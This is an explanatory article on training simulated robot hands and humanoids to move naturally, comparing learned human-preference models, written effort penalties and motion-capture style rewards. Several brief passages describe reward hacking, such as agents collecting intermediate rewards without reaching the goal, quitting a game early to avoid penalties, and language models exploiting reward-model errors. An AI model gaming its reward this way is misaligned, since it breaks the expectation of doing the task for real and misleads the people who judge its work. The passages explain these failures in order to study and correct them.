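# Using a learned model of human preferences to remove unnatural behaviour from reinforcement-learning agents

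## What the method corrects and how its parts fit together

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a scoring rule written by its designers rates the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Machines trained this way often do their task in a way no person would choose. For instance, a simulated robot hand catches a ball but ends up with its fingers twisted around each other. One remedy is to show people pairs of such performances, ask which looks more natural, and train a model to predict their answers. Adding that model's score to the original one penalises odd-looking solutions.

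Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, applied this remedy to pairs of simulated hands that throw, catch, open doors and unscrew bottles. In stills from their videos, they circle twisted fingers, over-stretched poses and joints whose movements are oddly correlated. They argue that people near a robot that moves this way might feel unsafe and doubt that it can do its job, and that human-like movement tends to use less energy and put less strain on the joints. The argument about energy and strain probably depends on the robot. The hand in their study copies a human hand in shape and size, so human habits have a fair chance of suiting it, but there is much less reason to assume they would suit a three-fingered gripper.

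### Why one reward permits many motions

At each time step the agent (the program that controls the hands) observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The trained rule by which it chooses actions from observations is its policy. The recorded sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way,

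$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. If two policies have the same expected return, they are equally good by this standard, however different they look on video.

The designers write a task reward to measure progress on the task itself. For the catching tasks, Ding and colleagues used this one:

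$$r = \exp[-0.2(\alpha d_t + d_r)] + c_4 f(a).$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the object and its goal position, $d_r$ is the difference between the object's orientation and the goal orientation, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The last term penalises the sum of the squared actions. This discourages large commands, but a twisted hand and a relaxed hand can have the same sum of squares, and no other term refers to the fingers. The rewards for doors, pots and similar objects can add the distance from each hand to the handle it should hold, which constrains the position of the hand but not the pose of its fingers.

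Each hand accepts 20 joint commands per time step, and in most of the tasks its base also moves and turns in six ways, which brings the total for a pair of hands to 52. A rigid object has only six coordinates, three for position and three for orientation. A reward that depends mostly on those six gives many different joint movements equal or nearly equal scores, and training settles on one that it happens to find. Throwing is an extreme case. Once the ball has left the hand, the fingers can no longer affect its flight, so only the penalty on large commands constrains their movement. One of the paper's examples of jarring motion is a hand whose fingers twist around each other after a throw.

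### A small score that settles ties

A regulariser is an added term in the training objective that steers the choice among solutions without defining the task. For example, training might find two ways to catch a ball. In one, the fingers close around the ball much as a person's would; in the other, the ball rests on crossed fingers. Both bring the ball to its target and earn a task reward of 1.0. The regulariser adds a naturalness score multiplied by a weight of 0.1. If the first catch scores 0.8 and the second 0.2, the totals are 1.08 and 1.02, so training favours the first.

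The weight on the naturalness score matters as much as the score itself. A hand that drops the ball while holding a natural pose might earn 0.3 for the task and 0.9 for naturalness. At a weight of 0.1, its total is 0.39, far below either catch. (All these numbers are invented.) At a weight of 2, the drop totals 2.1 and the knotted catch 1.4. An agent that had found only those two behaviours would then score higher by dropping the ball, so the added term would have started to define the task.

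Nobody has a ready formula for "looks natural", so the score has to be learned from examples. A reward model is a network trained to produce a reward. People choose between two trajectories, and training adjusts the network until it tends to give the preferred one the higher score. If people choose based on naturalness, the network is a naturalness model. Ding and colleagues asked people which of two behaviours looked more human-like, so "natural" in their study means natural for a person.

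The hand with knotted fingers does catch the ball, so its failure differs from the better-known problem of reward hacking, in which an agent collects high reward through a loophole without doing the intended job. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that gather intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that leave a game early to avoid negative rewards. In these cases the task reward itself is at fault, and the designers have to repair it. A naturalness term sized to break ties will not fix the problem, because the loophole usually earns more reward than the intended solution. If the loophole is worth 5 and the intended solution 3, adding 0.1 for style still leaves the loophole ahead. An agent can also exploit a loophole with graceful movements, which a naturalness model would not penalise.

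Some cases are hard to classify as either a hack or an odd style. For example, a grip that holds only because the simulator's friction is slightly wrong would complete the task in simulation but fail on a real hand. It is a hack if the designers wanted a real catch, but only an odd style if they wanted a simulated one.

### The simulated hands

Ding and colleagues worked in Bi-DexHands, a set of two-handed manipulation tasks that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning*. The tasks are built on Isaac Gym, a physics simulator that runs on a graphics processor and can simulate thousands of copies of a scene at once. With 2,048 copies, Chen and colleagues report more than 30,000 frames per second on a single card. Learning to control dozens of joints by trial and error needs that speed because it takes many steps;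 each of their benchmark runs took 100 million. The tasks remain in use, and *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies* (2026) uses some of them to evaluate another way of training robot policies.

The robot is the Shadow Hand, which is modelled on a typical man's hand and has 24 joints. Pairs of opposing tendons drive 20 of them. The other four, at the tips of the four fingers, are not driven independently, so the agent observes 24 joint positions per hand but chooses only 20 joint commands.

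Chen and colleagues matched the tasks to milestones in child development. Pushing a block corresponds to five or six months of age, opening and closing a door to 13 months, and catching a thrown object to 48 months. For two hands that each throw an object and catch the other's, the only comparison they could give was with adults. Ding and colleagues began with 20 tasks, all but one of them for two hands. After watching the first videos, they kept 17 and dropped three (swinging a cup, handling a kettle and closing a door outward) because the policies had so much difficulty completing them. The exclusion makes sense because the method is a tie-breaker between solutions, so it needs tasks that the policies can solve. In the cup task, the policies could also fail to produce any human-like movement for people to prefer, even with carefully chosen starting poses and elaborate reward design.

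### One pass through the cycle

The study begins with original policies, trained on the task reward alone. The researchers train several for each task and include a term in the objective that pushes the policies apart. Without this term, separate training runs tend to converge on one or a few styles, and a person comparing two videos that look the same has little basis for preferring one.

They then run the policies in the simulator and record videos. A labeller watches two videos of the same task side by side and picks the left one, the right one or "not sure". Each answer, called a comparison, takes 10 to 20 seconds, and the labeller needs only a brief introduction to the interface. The researchers consider this the main practical advantage over demonstrations. To give a demonstration, a person typically has to wear tracking equipment, and engineers have to translate human joint angles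 into robot ones.

Ding and colleagues train a single naturalness model on the comparisons from all the tasks. Its input is the joint positions and joint commands of one hand over eight consecutive frames, about a third of a second. It receives no information about the ball, the door or the bottle, or about where the hand is in space. They chose this narrow input so that one model could serve every task, assuming that human likeness depends mostly on how the fingers move relative to each other. With this input, the model cannot distinguish a catch from a drop if the fingers move alike in both, so it cannot replace the task reward.

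The researchers then fine-tune the existing policies on the task reward plus a weighted naturalness score. The fine-tuned policies behave differently from the original ones, so people compare new videos of them, and the researchers retrain the naturalness model on the enlarged set of comparisons. Ding and colleagues ran four rounds, each a full pass through this process.

### How the preference model and the KL penalty trade places

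Learning from comparisons predates its use on robot hands, and for most of its history the learned score was the agent's only objective. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a robot demonstrates a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses an estimate learned from the rankings to build new candidates. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), by Cheng and colleagues, presented a related approach developed independently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, applied the idea to deep neural networks, training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without ever observing a task reward.

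Language models made the approach famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. In the version that Ding and colleagues write down for comparison, training maximises the expected sum over time steps of

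$$r_{\text{HF}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid s)}.$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is a fixed reference policy, usually the same language model before this stage began. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own actions, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. The second term therefore penalises the policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the size of this KL penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training a language model can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

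On the robot hands these roles are reversed.

| | Language models | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | learned preference model | written task reward |
| Regulariser | KL penalty | learned preference model |
| Source of normal-looking behaviour | reference policy | human comparisons |

The last row explains much of the difference. A language model can already write fluently when it reaches this stage, and the reference policy preserves that fluency while the reward model steers it towards better answers. A hand trained from scratch on the task reward starts with no comparable skill. The natural choice of reference policy would be the original policy, which twists the fingers, and a KL penalty would keep the hand close to the behaviour people want to remove. Ding and colleagues do use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a policy moves in one update. But that limit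 is relative to the policy's latest version, so the policy can drift a long way over many updates.

They say they keep the task reward as the objective because looking human and performing the task well can diverge. On language tasks, they argue, a higher preference score mostly goes with better performance, but a hand can look completely human and still accomplish nothing.

The reversal also makes it less clear what to call the method. Ding and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey of that field to work in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. They exclude guidance that is "supplementary to a given objective", which fairly describes a naturalness score. The name matters less than whether advice from work on language models still applies. An error in a language model's preference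 model is an error in the goal, whereas the same error on the hands, where the score has a small weight, mostly makes the movement look less natural.

Language-model training has since gained a stage that more closely resembles the hands' training. Lambert separates preference tuning, which he regards as largely a matter of style, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on problems whose answers can be checked. The objective in the latter, as with the hands, is a score for getting the task done.

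## Deciding between a learned preference model, written penalties and human motion data

The task reward for the simulated hands doesn't specify how the fingers should look. Designers can fill that gap by training a model on human comparisons, writing a formula that penalises wasted effort, or recording people moving and rewarding the robot for resembling the recordings. The last two are worth considering first because, if either works, there is no need to collect human judgements.

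### Charging for torque and energy

A written penalty needs neither labellers nor recordings. It needs a designer who can name a measurable quantity that rises when movement looks wrong. Ding and colleagues tried torque (the turning force at each joint) and energy consumption, following earlier work on rotating objects in a robot's hand. If $u$ is the list of joint torques and $\dot q$ the list of joint velocities, the cost at each time step is

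$$s\,(0.01\,\lVert u\rVert^2 + 0.02\,u^{\top}\dot q),$$

where $s$ is the scale of the task reward, which keeps the penalty in proportion from one task to the next. The torque term charges for force even when a joint is still. The energy term multiplies force by speed, which gives mechanical power, so a joint that does not move adds nothing to it.

They trained policies with this penalty on four tasks, using five random seeds (independent training runs) for each. The success rates were:

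| Task | Original policy | With naturalness model | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing and catching | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Handing over an object | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Uncapping a pen | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

On throwing and handing over, the penalties reduced success no more than the naturalness model did. The gap in the averages comes from the bottle and the pen. With the bottle, the fingers that should have twisted the cap stayed almost straight throughout, and the success rate was zero. One would expect this from the formula, because it penalises the torque and movement needed to grip and turn a cap, while a stiff, straight finger incurs very little penalty.

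The penalties reduced needless motion but did not remove the faults that people object to. Ding and colleagues still saw twisted fingers in the throwing task and oddly stretched fingers in the handover and pen tasks. They judged this from their own videos and do not report asking labellers to compare the penalised policies with the others.

The experiment is weaker evidence against written penalties than it appears from the averages. It tested only one pair of coefficients. The failure on the bottle task is too complete to be bad luck, but the penalty may just have been too strong for that task. Timing could also matter. Effort seems to have been penalised from the start of training, whereas the naturalness model was added only once the policies could do their tasks. If effort is heavily penalised before a policy has learned that turning a cap earns reward, training can easily settle on keeping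 the hand still. A penalty that starts at zero and grows later might avoid this.

Penalties on torque and power also don't directly target crossed fingers, because they measure effort rather than pose. A designer could add a penalty for every frame in which two neighbouring fingertips have swapped sides, which would probably stop the crossing. Over-stretched fingers would then need a second term and strangely coordinated joints a third, each with a weight to tune.

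Written terms do better when the desired property is easy to express. Liu and Lau (2025), in *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, cite earlier work that produced symmetric two-legged walking using only reward design and a training curriculum. Symmetry is easy to write as a formula because one can compare the left leg with the right. However, they warn that the resulting gait is highly sensitive to which terms the designer includes and how each is weighted.

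### Does human-like movement save energy?

Ding and colleagues claim that human-like movement uses less energy. If so, penalising energy use should have made the hands move in a more human-like way, but it did not.

The bottle task is a poor test of the claim because the penalised hands never opened the bottle, and the lowest-energy way to fail is little evidence of what the lowest-energy way to succeed looks like. The throwing task is a better test because the penalised hands succeeded about as often as the hands tuned for naturalness, and their fingers still twisted. But training may have settled on a mediocre throw and missed one that was more human-like and used less energy. The paper also gives no energy measurements for the naturalness-tuned policies, so the claim remains unsupported rather than refuted.

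There is some reason to doubt that penalising energy use makes movement look natural in general. How much energy a movement takes depends on muscles, tendons and body weight in a person, and on motors in a robot, so the most economical movements may differ. A twisted finger that holds still uses no mechanical power, so the penalty would count only the torque that keeps it in place.

### Learning a style from recordings

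Motion capture records how a person moves, often with cameras that track markers on the body. The most direct way to use a recording is to pick one clip and reward the robot for matching its pose in each frame. This works for a single skill, but with many clips, something has to choose which one the robot should follow at each moment. The robot also loses reward whenever its task requires it to move differently from the clip.

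Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, removed the need to choose a clip. The name stands for adversarial motion priors, and their subjects were simulated characters for animation, including a humanoid, a dog and a T-Rex. They train a network, the discriminator, on pairs of consecutive frames. It learns to output 1 for frames from the recordings and −1 for frames that the character produced. Its output $D$ then becomes a style reward:

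$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\,[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2].$$

The style reward is 1 for movement that passes for a recording ($D = 1$), 0.75 for movement scored as undecided ($D = 0$), and 0 for an obvious fake ($D = -1$). In every task, the total reward gives equal weight to the task reward and the style reward. The character can therefore adopt the general manner of the recordings without reproducing any one of them.

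Like the naturalness model for the hands, a discriminator scores short stretches of movement without any information about the task. But the naturalness model learns from comparisons, which show that one movement looks better than another even when both look poor. A discriminator learns only whether movement resembles the recordings, so it also gives low scores to good-looking movement that nobody recorded.

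The discriminator also keeps changing while the character trains, because it must learn to distinguish the character's latest movements from the recordings. Peng and colleagues describe this kind of training as highly unstable. To stabilise it, they penalise sharp changes in the discriminator's output in response to small changes in recorded movement, and they train it on the character's older attempts as well as recent ones. The naturalness model for the hands avoids this source of instability because it stays fixed while the policies train against it.

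### Fitting human motion to a robot's body

Few robots have a person's proportions or joints, so engineers have to adapt a recording of human motion to the robot's body before the robot can learn from it. This is called retargeting. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) describes how a team from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics did this for three humanoid robots.

They begin with an intermediate skeleton that has human-like joints but the robot's limb lengths. An optimiser searches over the whole clip at once for poses that keep the skeleton's head, torso, arms, hands, pelvis, knees and feet aligned with the person's. They also scale the clip's duration by the square root of the size ratio, because shorter legs swing faster under the same gravity. For a robot at 81% of the person's size, a ten-second walk would last nine seconds.

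The second step maps the skeleton onto the robot's real joints. Constraints keep the limbs from passing through each other or the floor. Where the recording doesn't determine a joint's position, small penalties keep it moving slowly and close to a neutral pose. Even this method therefore depends on some written rules about what looks normal.

Retargeted motion is not always physically possible. Zhang and colleagues report that such errors are common, and Peng and colleagues note that a different body may be unable to reproduce a person's movements exactly, although their style reward worked anyway. These errors probably do more harm on hands than on legs. Hardly anyone will notice a one-centimetre error in a swinging arm, but the same error at the fingertip can make the finger miss a bottle cap.

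Comparisons avoid the problem because people judge videos of the robot itself. However, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously measure how the methods differ in cost and effort.

### Recent results with motion data

When someone pushes a walking robot, it may have to fling out an arm to stay upright, but a reward for matching a motion clip discourages this. *Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by training a network on retargeted recordings of human walking. The network uses the last half second of leg movement and the commanded velocity to predict what the upper body should be doing. Its output includes 17 upper-body joint angles and gait features such as step length and step width.

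During training, the robot earns extra reward for staying close to these predictions. The weight on that reward stays at zero until the policy can balance and recover from pushes, and then rises. The predictions depend on what the legs are doing, so they change when the robot stumbles, while a motion clip continues unchanged.

The comparison used a Unitree G1 humanoid, mostly in simulation. Style error is the distance between the robot's upper-body movement and the human clip, after correcting for small differences in timing. It was 2.41 for a policy trained on the task reward alone and 0.31 with Predictive Style Matching. Under pushes, the task-reward policy fell in 4.1% of trials and the style-matching policy in 4.4%, a difference well within the noise. A policy that followed clips had the lowest style error, but it fell in 21.5% of trials and took 1.8 seconds to return to the commanded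 velocity, about twice as long as the others. Nedelchev and colleagues did not test adversarial motion priors under the same conditions.

Zhang and colleagues faced a related problem because recordings cover only some of the movements a user may ask for. They recorded about three hours of human locomotion at many speeds and in many directions, and trained a teacher policy to follow the full-body recordings. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from the robot's own sensors and a velocity command. Finally, they fine-tuned the second policy with half of the simulated robots following recordings and half obeying arbitrary commands.

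On eight test movements with a simulated G1, the finished policy's joint angles differed from the retargeted recordings by an average of 0.055 radians (about three degrees). When the half-and-half split was replaced with commands only, the torso wiggled and the arms swung unnaturally. With recordings only, the robot fell when told to sidestep, because the dataset contains little sideways movement. The balanced policy resisted pushes about as well as one trained without human data, but it took longer to reach high speeds. The researchers attribute this to how gradually people accelerate.

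Motion data now exist for hands as well. In *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Shadow Hand, which Ding and colleagues also used, to imitate about 2,200 recorded sequences of people handling objects with the right hand. They then trained it to adapt the movements to particular objects. On familiar objects, adding the imitation stage raised grasping success from 85.4% to 87.9% and a human-likeness score from 5.2 to 8.2.

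Their imitation stage also penalises power, computed from joint torques and velocities much like the energy term that performed so badly on the bottle task. But this stage also rewards the fingers for following human movements, so staying still is not the obvious way to save effort. A power penalty therefore need not make this hand freeze if another part of the reward guides its movement.

All three results depend on substitutes for human judgement. The walking studies measure closeness to recordings, and Zhao and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate image sequences of the grasps. Closeness to a recording is a reasonable stand-in for naturalness, but a motion with a small average error could still have one badly placed finger that every viewer would notice. The study of comparisons asked people, so its evidence about appearance is more direct, although its technique is older.

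### Conditions that favour comparisons

Comparisons are most useful when people can recognise a fault but nobody can write it down. A quick test is to ask a few viewers what is wrong. If they all answer that the robot drags its left foot, a written penalty for dragging it takes less work than a learned model and is easier to inspect. If they agree on which video looks better but give different reasons, or none, a formula is unlikely to capture what they see.

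The choice also depends on whether suitable recordings exist. They must show the right kind of activity, cover the situations the robot will meet, and come from a body similar enough to the robot's for retargeting to work. For walking humanoids and ordinary grasping, the work since 2021 makes recordings the natural first choice. The case for preference comparisons is stronger when the robot has an unusual body or nobody has recorded the task. Peng and colleagues used some clips that artists had animated by hand. Hand animation helps with imaginary creatures, but the animator must already know how the creature should move.

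When no recordings of human motion are available, a simple physical model can sometimes guide the agent instead of human preferences. Liu and Lau first train a simulated walker made of a single mass on two springy legs, then use a discriminator to make a full humanoid match the walker's body height and foot positions. They report stable, symmetric gaits at 1 and 4 metres per second without any human data. Simple physical models of walking are long established, but there is no obvious equivalent for a task such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

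Finally, the policy should already succeed at the task, a requirement that ruled out the kettle task for the simulated hands. People comparing behaviours can only choose between things the robot already does, while a demonstration or recording can show it how to do something new. A team whose robot still fails most of the time would probably gain more from recordings or from repairing the task reward.

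These methods also combine well. The reward for the simulated hands included a penalty on large commands before anyone compared videos, and Nedelchev and colleagues penalise their walking policy for foot slip and for exceeding joint limits, in addition to giving it a style reward. Known hazards should have written penalties in any case, because a labeller watching a video cannot see that a motor is close to its limit.

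### Whether human-like is better

Odd movement sometimes suits the machine. A robot whose wrist can turn all the way round wastes time if it turns the wrist back halfway through a job, as a person would have to. Human-like movement can also reduce performance, as the humanoids' slower acceleration shows, and on the hands it came with some overall loss of task success. The Atlas D1, one of the humanoids in Zhang and colleagues' study, has feet unlike a person's and still learned to roll from heel to toe. The researchers present this as a success in preserving human style, but do not show that a foot of that shape benefits from rolling.

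The usual reasons given for making agents move naturally are trust, wear and predictability, but they have less evidence behind them than their frequency suggests. Jarring movements plausibly make people feel unsafe, but the labellers in the study by Ding and colleagues judged only which video looked more human-like, and nobody measured trust. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that people find human-like movement easier to anticipate, but their own experiments measured tracking, falls and resemblance to recordings, not whether bystanders could tell what the robot would do next. One could test that by stopping a video halfway through a movement and asking viewers how it will end.

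The argument about wear is no better supported, since the hand study reports no joint loads. The closest thing to evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who observed that heel-to-toe rolling transferred momentum more smoothly and made steps quieter than a policy trained without human data. That may well mean less strain on the robot, but they did not measure strain.

There is a little direct evidence that tuning policies for naturalness can help on a real robot. Ding and colleagues ran policies on a real Shadow Hand to uncap a pen and move a cube, and the versions tuned for naturalness moved more smoothly and did the tasks better. They show two trials for each setting and warn that fine-tuning will not improve task performance in general.

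The choice therefore depends on why the unnatural movement is a problem. If the concern is energy use or wear, engineers should measure torque and power and reduce them directly, because looking human is at best a rough guide to energy use or wear. If people will work beside the robot or watch it on a screen, its appearance matters, and their judgement is the relevant measure. If a robot works reliably behind a fence, there may be no reason to change how it moves.

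## Producing behaviours and asking people to compare them

The comparisons need policies that do the same task in visibly different ways, and ordinary training may not supply them.

### Why separate training runs look alike

A random seed sets the initial weights of a policy's network and the random variation in the actions it tries. Everything else is the same in every run, including the task reward, the starting pose of the hands and the learning algorithm. Early in training the hands move more or less at random, and training reinforces whichever movements earn slightly more reward. If one way of getting the ball across is much easier to find by chance than the others, most runs will probably learn it, whatever the seed.

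Ding and colleagues therefore train the policies one after another and penalise each new policy for acting like its predecessors. If $S$ is the set of policies already trained, the penalty, which they call a diversity loss, is

$$l_d(S) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\pi_i \in S}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{a \sim \pi_\theta} \Big[ -\frac{1}{1 + L_i(a)} \Big], \qquad L_i(a) = \log \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy and $\pi_i$ is one of the earlier ones. The formula takes the log-probability of the new policy's actions under each earlier policy and averages it over the actions and over all the earlier policies. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual PPO loss. The first policy has no predecessors, so it trains on the task reward alone.

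The penalty's bracketed term is 0.5 at a log-probability of −3, 0.125 at −9 and about 0.06 at −19. A new policy therefore gains a lot by leaving an earlier policy's style, but very little by moving even further away. This suits the researchers' aim, which is to find different ways of catching a ball, not the strangest possible way. The formula is undefined at −1, where the denominator is zero. Joint commands are continuous, so $\pi_i$ is a probability density, and its logarithm can pass through −1 as a policy becomes less random. With 20 or more joints and noisy actions, the value normally starts far below −1, but anyone reusing the formula should check that it stays there.

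The loss also compares commands, which are target angles for the joints, rather than how the motion looks. If a finger is already pressing against a bottle, a policy can command a deeper bend, and the finger will press harder without changing its pose. The loss would count this as a difference, although nobody watching a video could see it.

### How well the diversity loss works

Ding and colleagues tested the loss on three tasks that their policies usually complete. They compared it against training with no bonus and training with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its own choices random. For each method and task, they trained ten policies for 20,000 episodes (attempts at the task), recorded ten trajectories from each policy, and measured the average distance between trajectories from different policies, using only joint positions.

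| Task | Measure | No bonus | Entropy bonus | Diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over an object | Success (%) | 85.4 ± 26.5 | 77.3 ± 23.3 | 85.2 ± 26.3 |
| | Distance | 53.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Uncapping a pen | Success (%) | 74.8 ± 38.9 | 70.4 ± 36.7 | 89.3 ± 27.7 |
| | Distance | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| Throwing and catching | Success (%) | 76.2 ± 23.5 | 65.4 ± 26.7 | 81.3 ± 24.5 |
| | Distance | 53.8 | 54.7 | 57.3 |

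The diversity loss gave the largest distance on every task, but the gain over no bonus was 11% for handing over, 6% for throwing and less than 1% for the pen. The success rates vary too much to support a firm conclusion. The largest improvement in success, 14.5 percentage points on the pen, is about one standard error if the ± figures are standard deviations across the ten policies. The loss probably does no serious harm to success, but it is unclear whether it helps.

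The entropy bonus did worse than the diversity loss on all six measures. This is not surprising, because the bonus makes each policy more random from moment to moment, and ten policies can all be random in this way and still share the same style.

The table also shows little sign of the problem that the loss is supposed to solve. If ordinary runs settled on one style, their distance should be far below the distance with the diversity loss, but on the pen the two are almost equal. Distance is an imperfect measure, however, because two hands that make the same movement half a second apart can be far apart at every frame. The researchers also plotted the joint positions with t-SNE, a technique that places similar data points close together on a flat map, and each policy formed its own cluster. This shows that each policy has recognisable habits, but a viewer might not notice them. A more useful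 test would have been to show labellers pairs from pools trained with and without the loss and count the "not sure" answers, but Ding and colleagues do not report one.

### Keeping the checkpoints that complete the task

Each round used ten policies per task. In the first round, the researchers tested saved copies of each policy, called checkpoints, at intervals of 1,000 episodes and kept only those that completed the task. They then recorded five trajectories from each checkpoint they kept. This produced about 12,300 trajectories across the 20 tasks, or roughly 12 checkpoints per policy out of a possible 20. In later rounds, they fine-tuned the previous round's policies for 5,000 episodes. Each later round produced about 4,100 trajectories across the 17 remaining tasks, or about five checkpoints per policy.

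The selection prevents differences in competence from affecting the comparisons. If one hand catches the ball and the other drops it, many people will favour the catch even when asked about style. Because the naturalness model receives only joint data, it would learn to score the catching hand's finger movements as more natural, and this error could then affect other tasks, such as opening a door.

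In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) took a similar precaution when they asked people to compare human players and artificial agents moving through a video game. They trained all their agents to reach the goal in about 12 seconds of play, so that differences in skill could not explain differences in how human the agents looked.

For the hands, the standard for "completing the task" seems to have been fairly loose. Operating a switch passed the selection even though its success rate in the study's final figures is zero, both with and without the naturalness model. Labellers on that task were probably comparing attempts that came close.

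### When no behaviour in the pool looks natural

On the abandoned cup task, the pool contained no human-like movement for people to prefer. Suppose every policy swings the cup by pushing the handle with its knuckles. People can say which version looks least bad, but they can't choose one that wraps its fingers around the handle, because they are never shown one.

Ding and colleagues think it could be very hard to reach human-like movement on this task with a naturalness model, even after many rounds. They add that the model's scores on this task may not match people's preferences.

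Repeated rounds can sometimes take a policy beyond the behaviours in the original pool. If people consistently prefer slightly less twisted fingers, the preference model may score untwisted fingers higher still, and fine-tuning may produce them. But this works only if each small step towards the natural movement is rewarded. Fingers can untwist a little at a time, but a hand that pushes the cup with its knuckles would have to stop pushing before it could grasp the handle, and it would probably lose task reward throughout the change.

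The kettle task failed for a different reason. The policies never learned to do it, even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. The kettle task needs a better reward or some other way of finding a solution, whereas the cup task needs an example of the natural movement, perhaps from a demonstration. A researcher can discover either problem by watching the videos in the pool before recruiting any labellers. If none looks natural, collecting comparisons is unlikely to produce natural behaviour.

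### The labelling interface and its cost

Ding and colleagues built a public website where labellers compared behaviours side by side and answered "left", "right" or "not sure". Five labellers supplied 1,000 comparisons per round at 10 to 20 seconds each, or 2.8 to 5.6 hours of work in total. Four rounds take 11 to 22 hours, which is about 2.2 to 4.4 hours per labeller. At $15 an hour, all four rounds would cost about $170 to $330.

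Preparing the pool can take as much human time as labelling it. The first round had 20 tasks, ten policies per task and up to 20 checkpoints per policy, so the researchers had up to 4,000 checkpoints to look at. Spending ten seconds on each would take another 11 hours, and the person doing it needs to know what completing the task looks like.

The 4,000 comparisons also provide little data for each task. Each round's 1,000 comparisons are spread over 17 tasks, which gives about 59 per task. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so people compare each pair only once or twice per round, and some of their answers will be "not sure". The method therefore depends on the naturalness model applying what it learns about fingers in one task to the others.

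The videos show whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which save labelling time when a task is long. Ding and colleagues argue that the hand tasks are short enough to show in full and that clips would make it harder for labellers to give useful answers. For example, if a video started after the throw, the viewer would have to guess what the hands are meant to do.

Labellers judge each trajectory as a whole, so their answers don't show which moment decided them. For example, a hand may reach for the ball naturally but twist its fingers after letting go. Ding and colleagues cut each trajectory into overlapping pieces of eight frames and give every piece the whole trajectory's label. That turns 1,000 comparisons into 100,000 to 200,000 training samples, many of which must be mislabelled. Letting labellers click on the moment that decided their answer would recover some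 of this information and take them an extra second or two.

Labellers may also answer before the longest trajectories finish playing. Trajectories run from 20 to 600 time steps, and at the study's rate of about 24 frames per second, the longest lasts about 25 seconds. A labeller who answers within 20 seconds has not watched it to the end, unless the video plays faster.

### How the question changes the answer

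People could give different answers about the same pair of videos depending on whether they are asked "Which looks more natural?", "Which looks more like a person?" or "Which would you rather stand next to?" Ding and colleagues asked about human likeness but do not give their exact question.

Human likeness has more than one meaning. Milani and colleagues asked which video more closely resembled how people navigate in reality. They chose not to ask whether a person or a program was in control, because they wanted game characters that move convincingly, not ones that deceive players. Asking who is in control can lead people to reason differently. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), people judged whether a human or a computer was controlling a virtual figure, and one of them found a movement "too smooth" and suspected a computer. Someone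 who judged robot hands this way might prefer unsteady movements to smooth ones.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) measured how much the set-up matters. Their subjects learned a delivery game on a grid, in which an ordinary move loses one point, a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. The subjects then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. Teaching everyone the scoring let the researchers study how people turn known scores into preferences.

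The researchers concentrated on two ways a person might compare paths. One is to add up the points collected along each path, which they call partial return. The other is to judge how far each path's moves fall short of the best available ones, which they call regret. Suppose one path picks up a coin while heading away from the destination, and the other heads towards the destination without yet reaching it. The first path is better by partial return, but the second is better by regret.

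The researchers tried to push people towards one rule or the other, with a separate control group for each kind of push:

| What changed | People per group | Shift towards adding up points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic shown beside each path | 39–43 | clear | clear |
| Training in the rule | 10 | clear | clear |
| Training in the rule, then a different game | 10 | clear | none |
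| Wording of the question | 9 | small | not significant |

In the first experiment, nobody told the subjects to use the numbers on the screen, yet their answers moved towards agreeing with them. In the last experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while one of the other two groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the other saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording the question has less effect than training, but it takes no extra effort. Answers to either new question led to better learned rewards more often than the control group's answers did.

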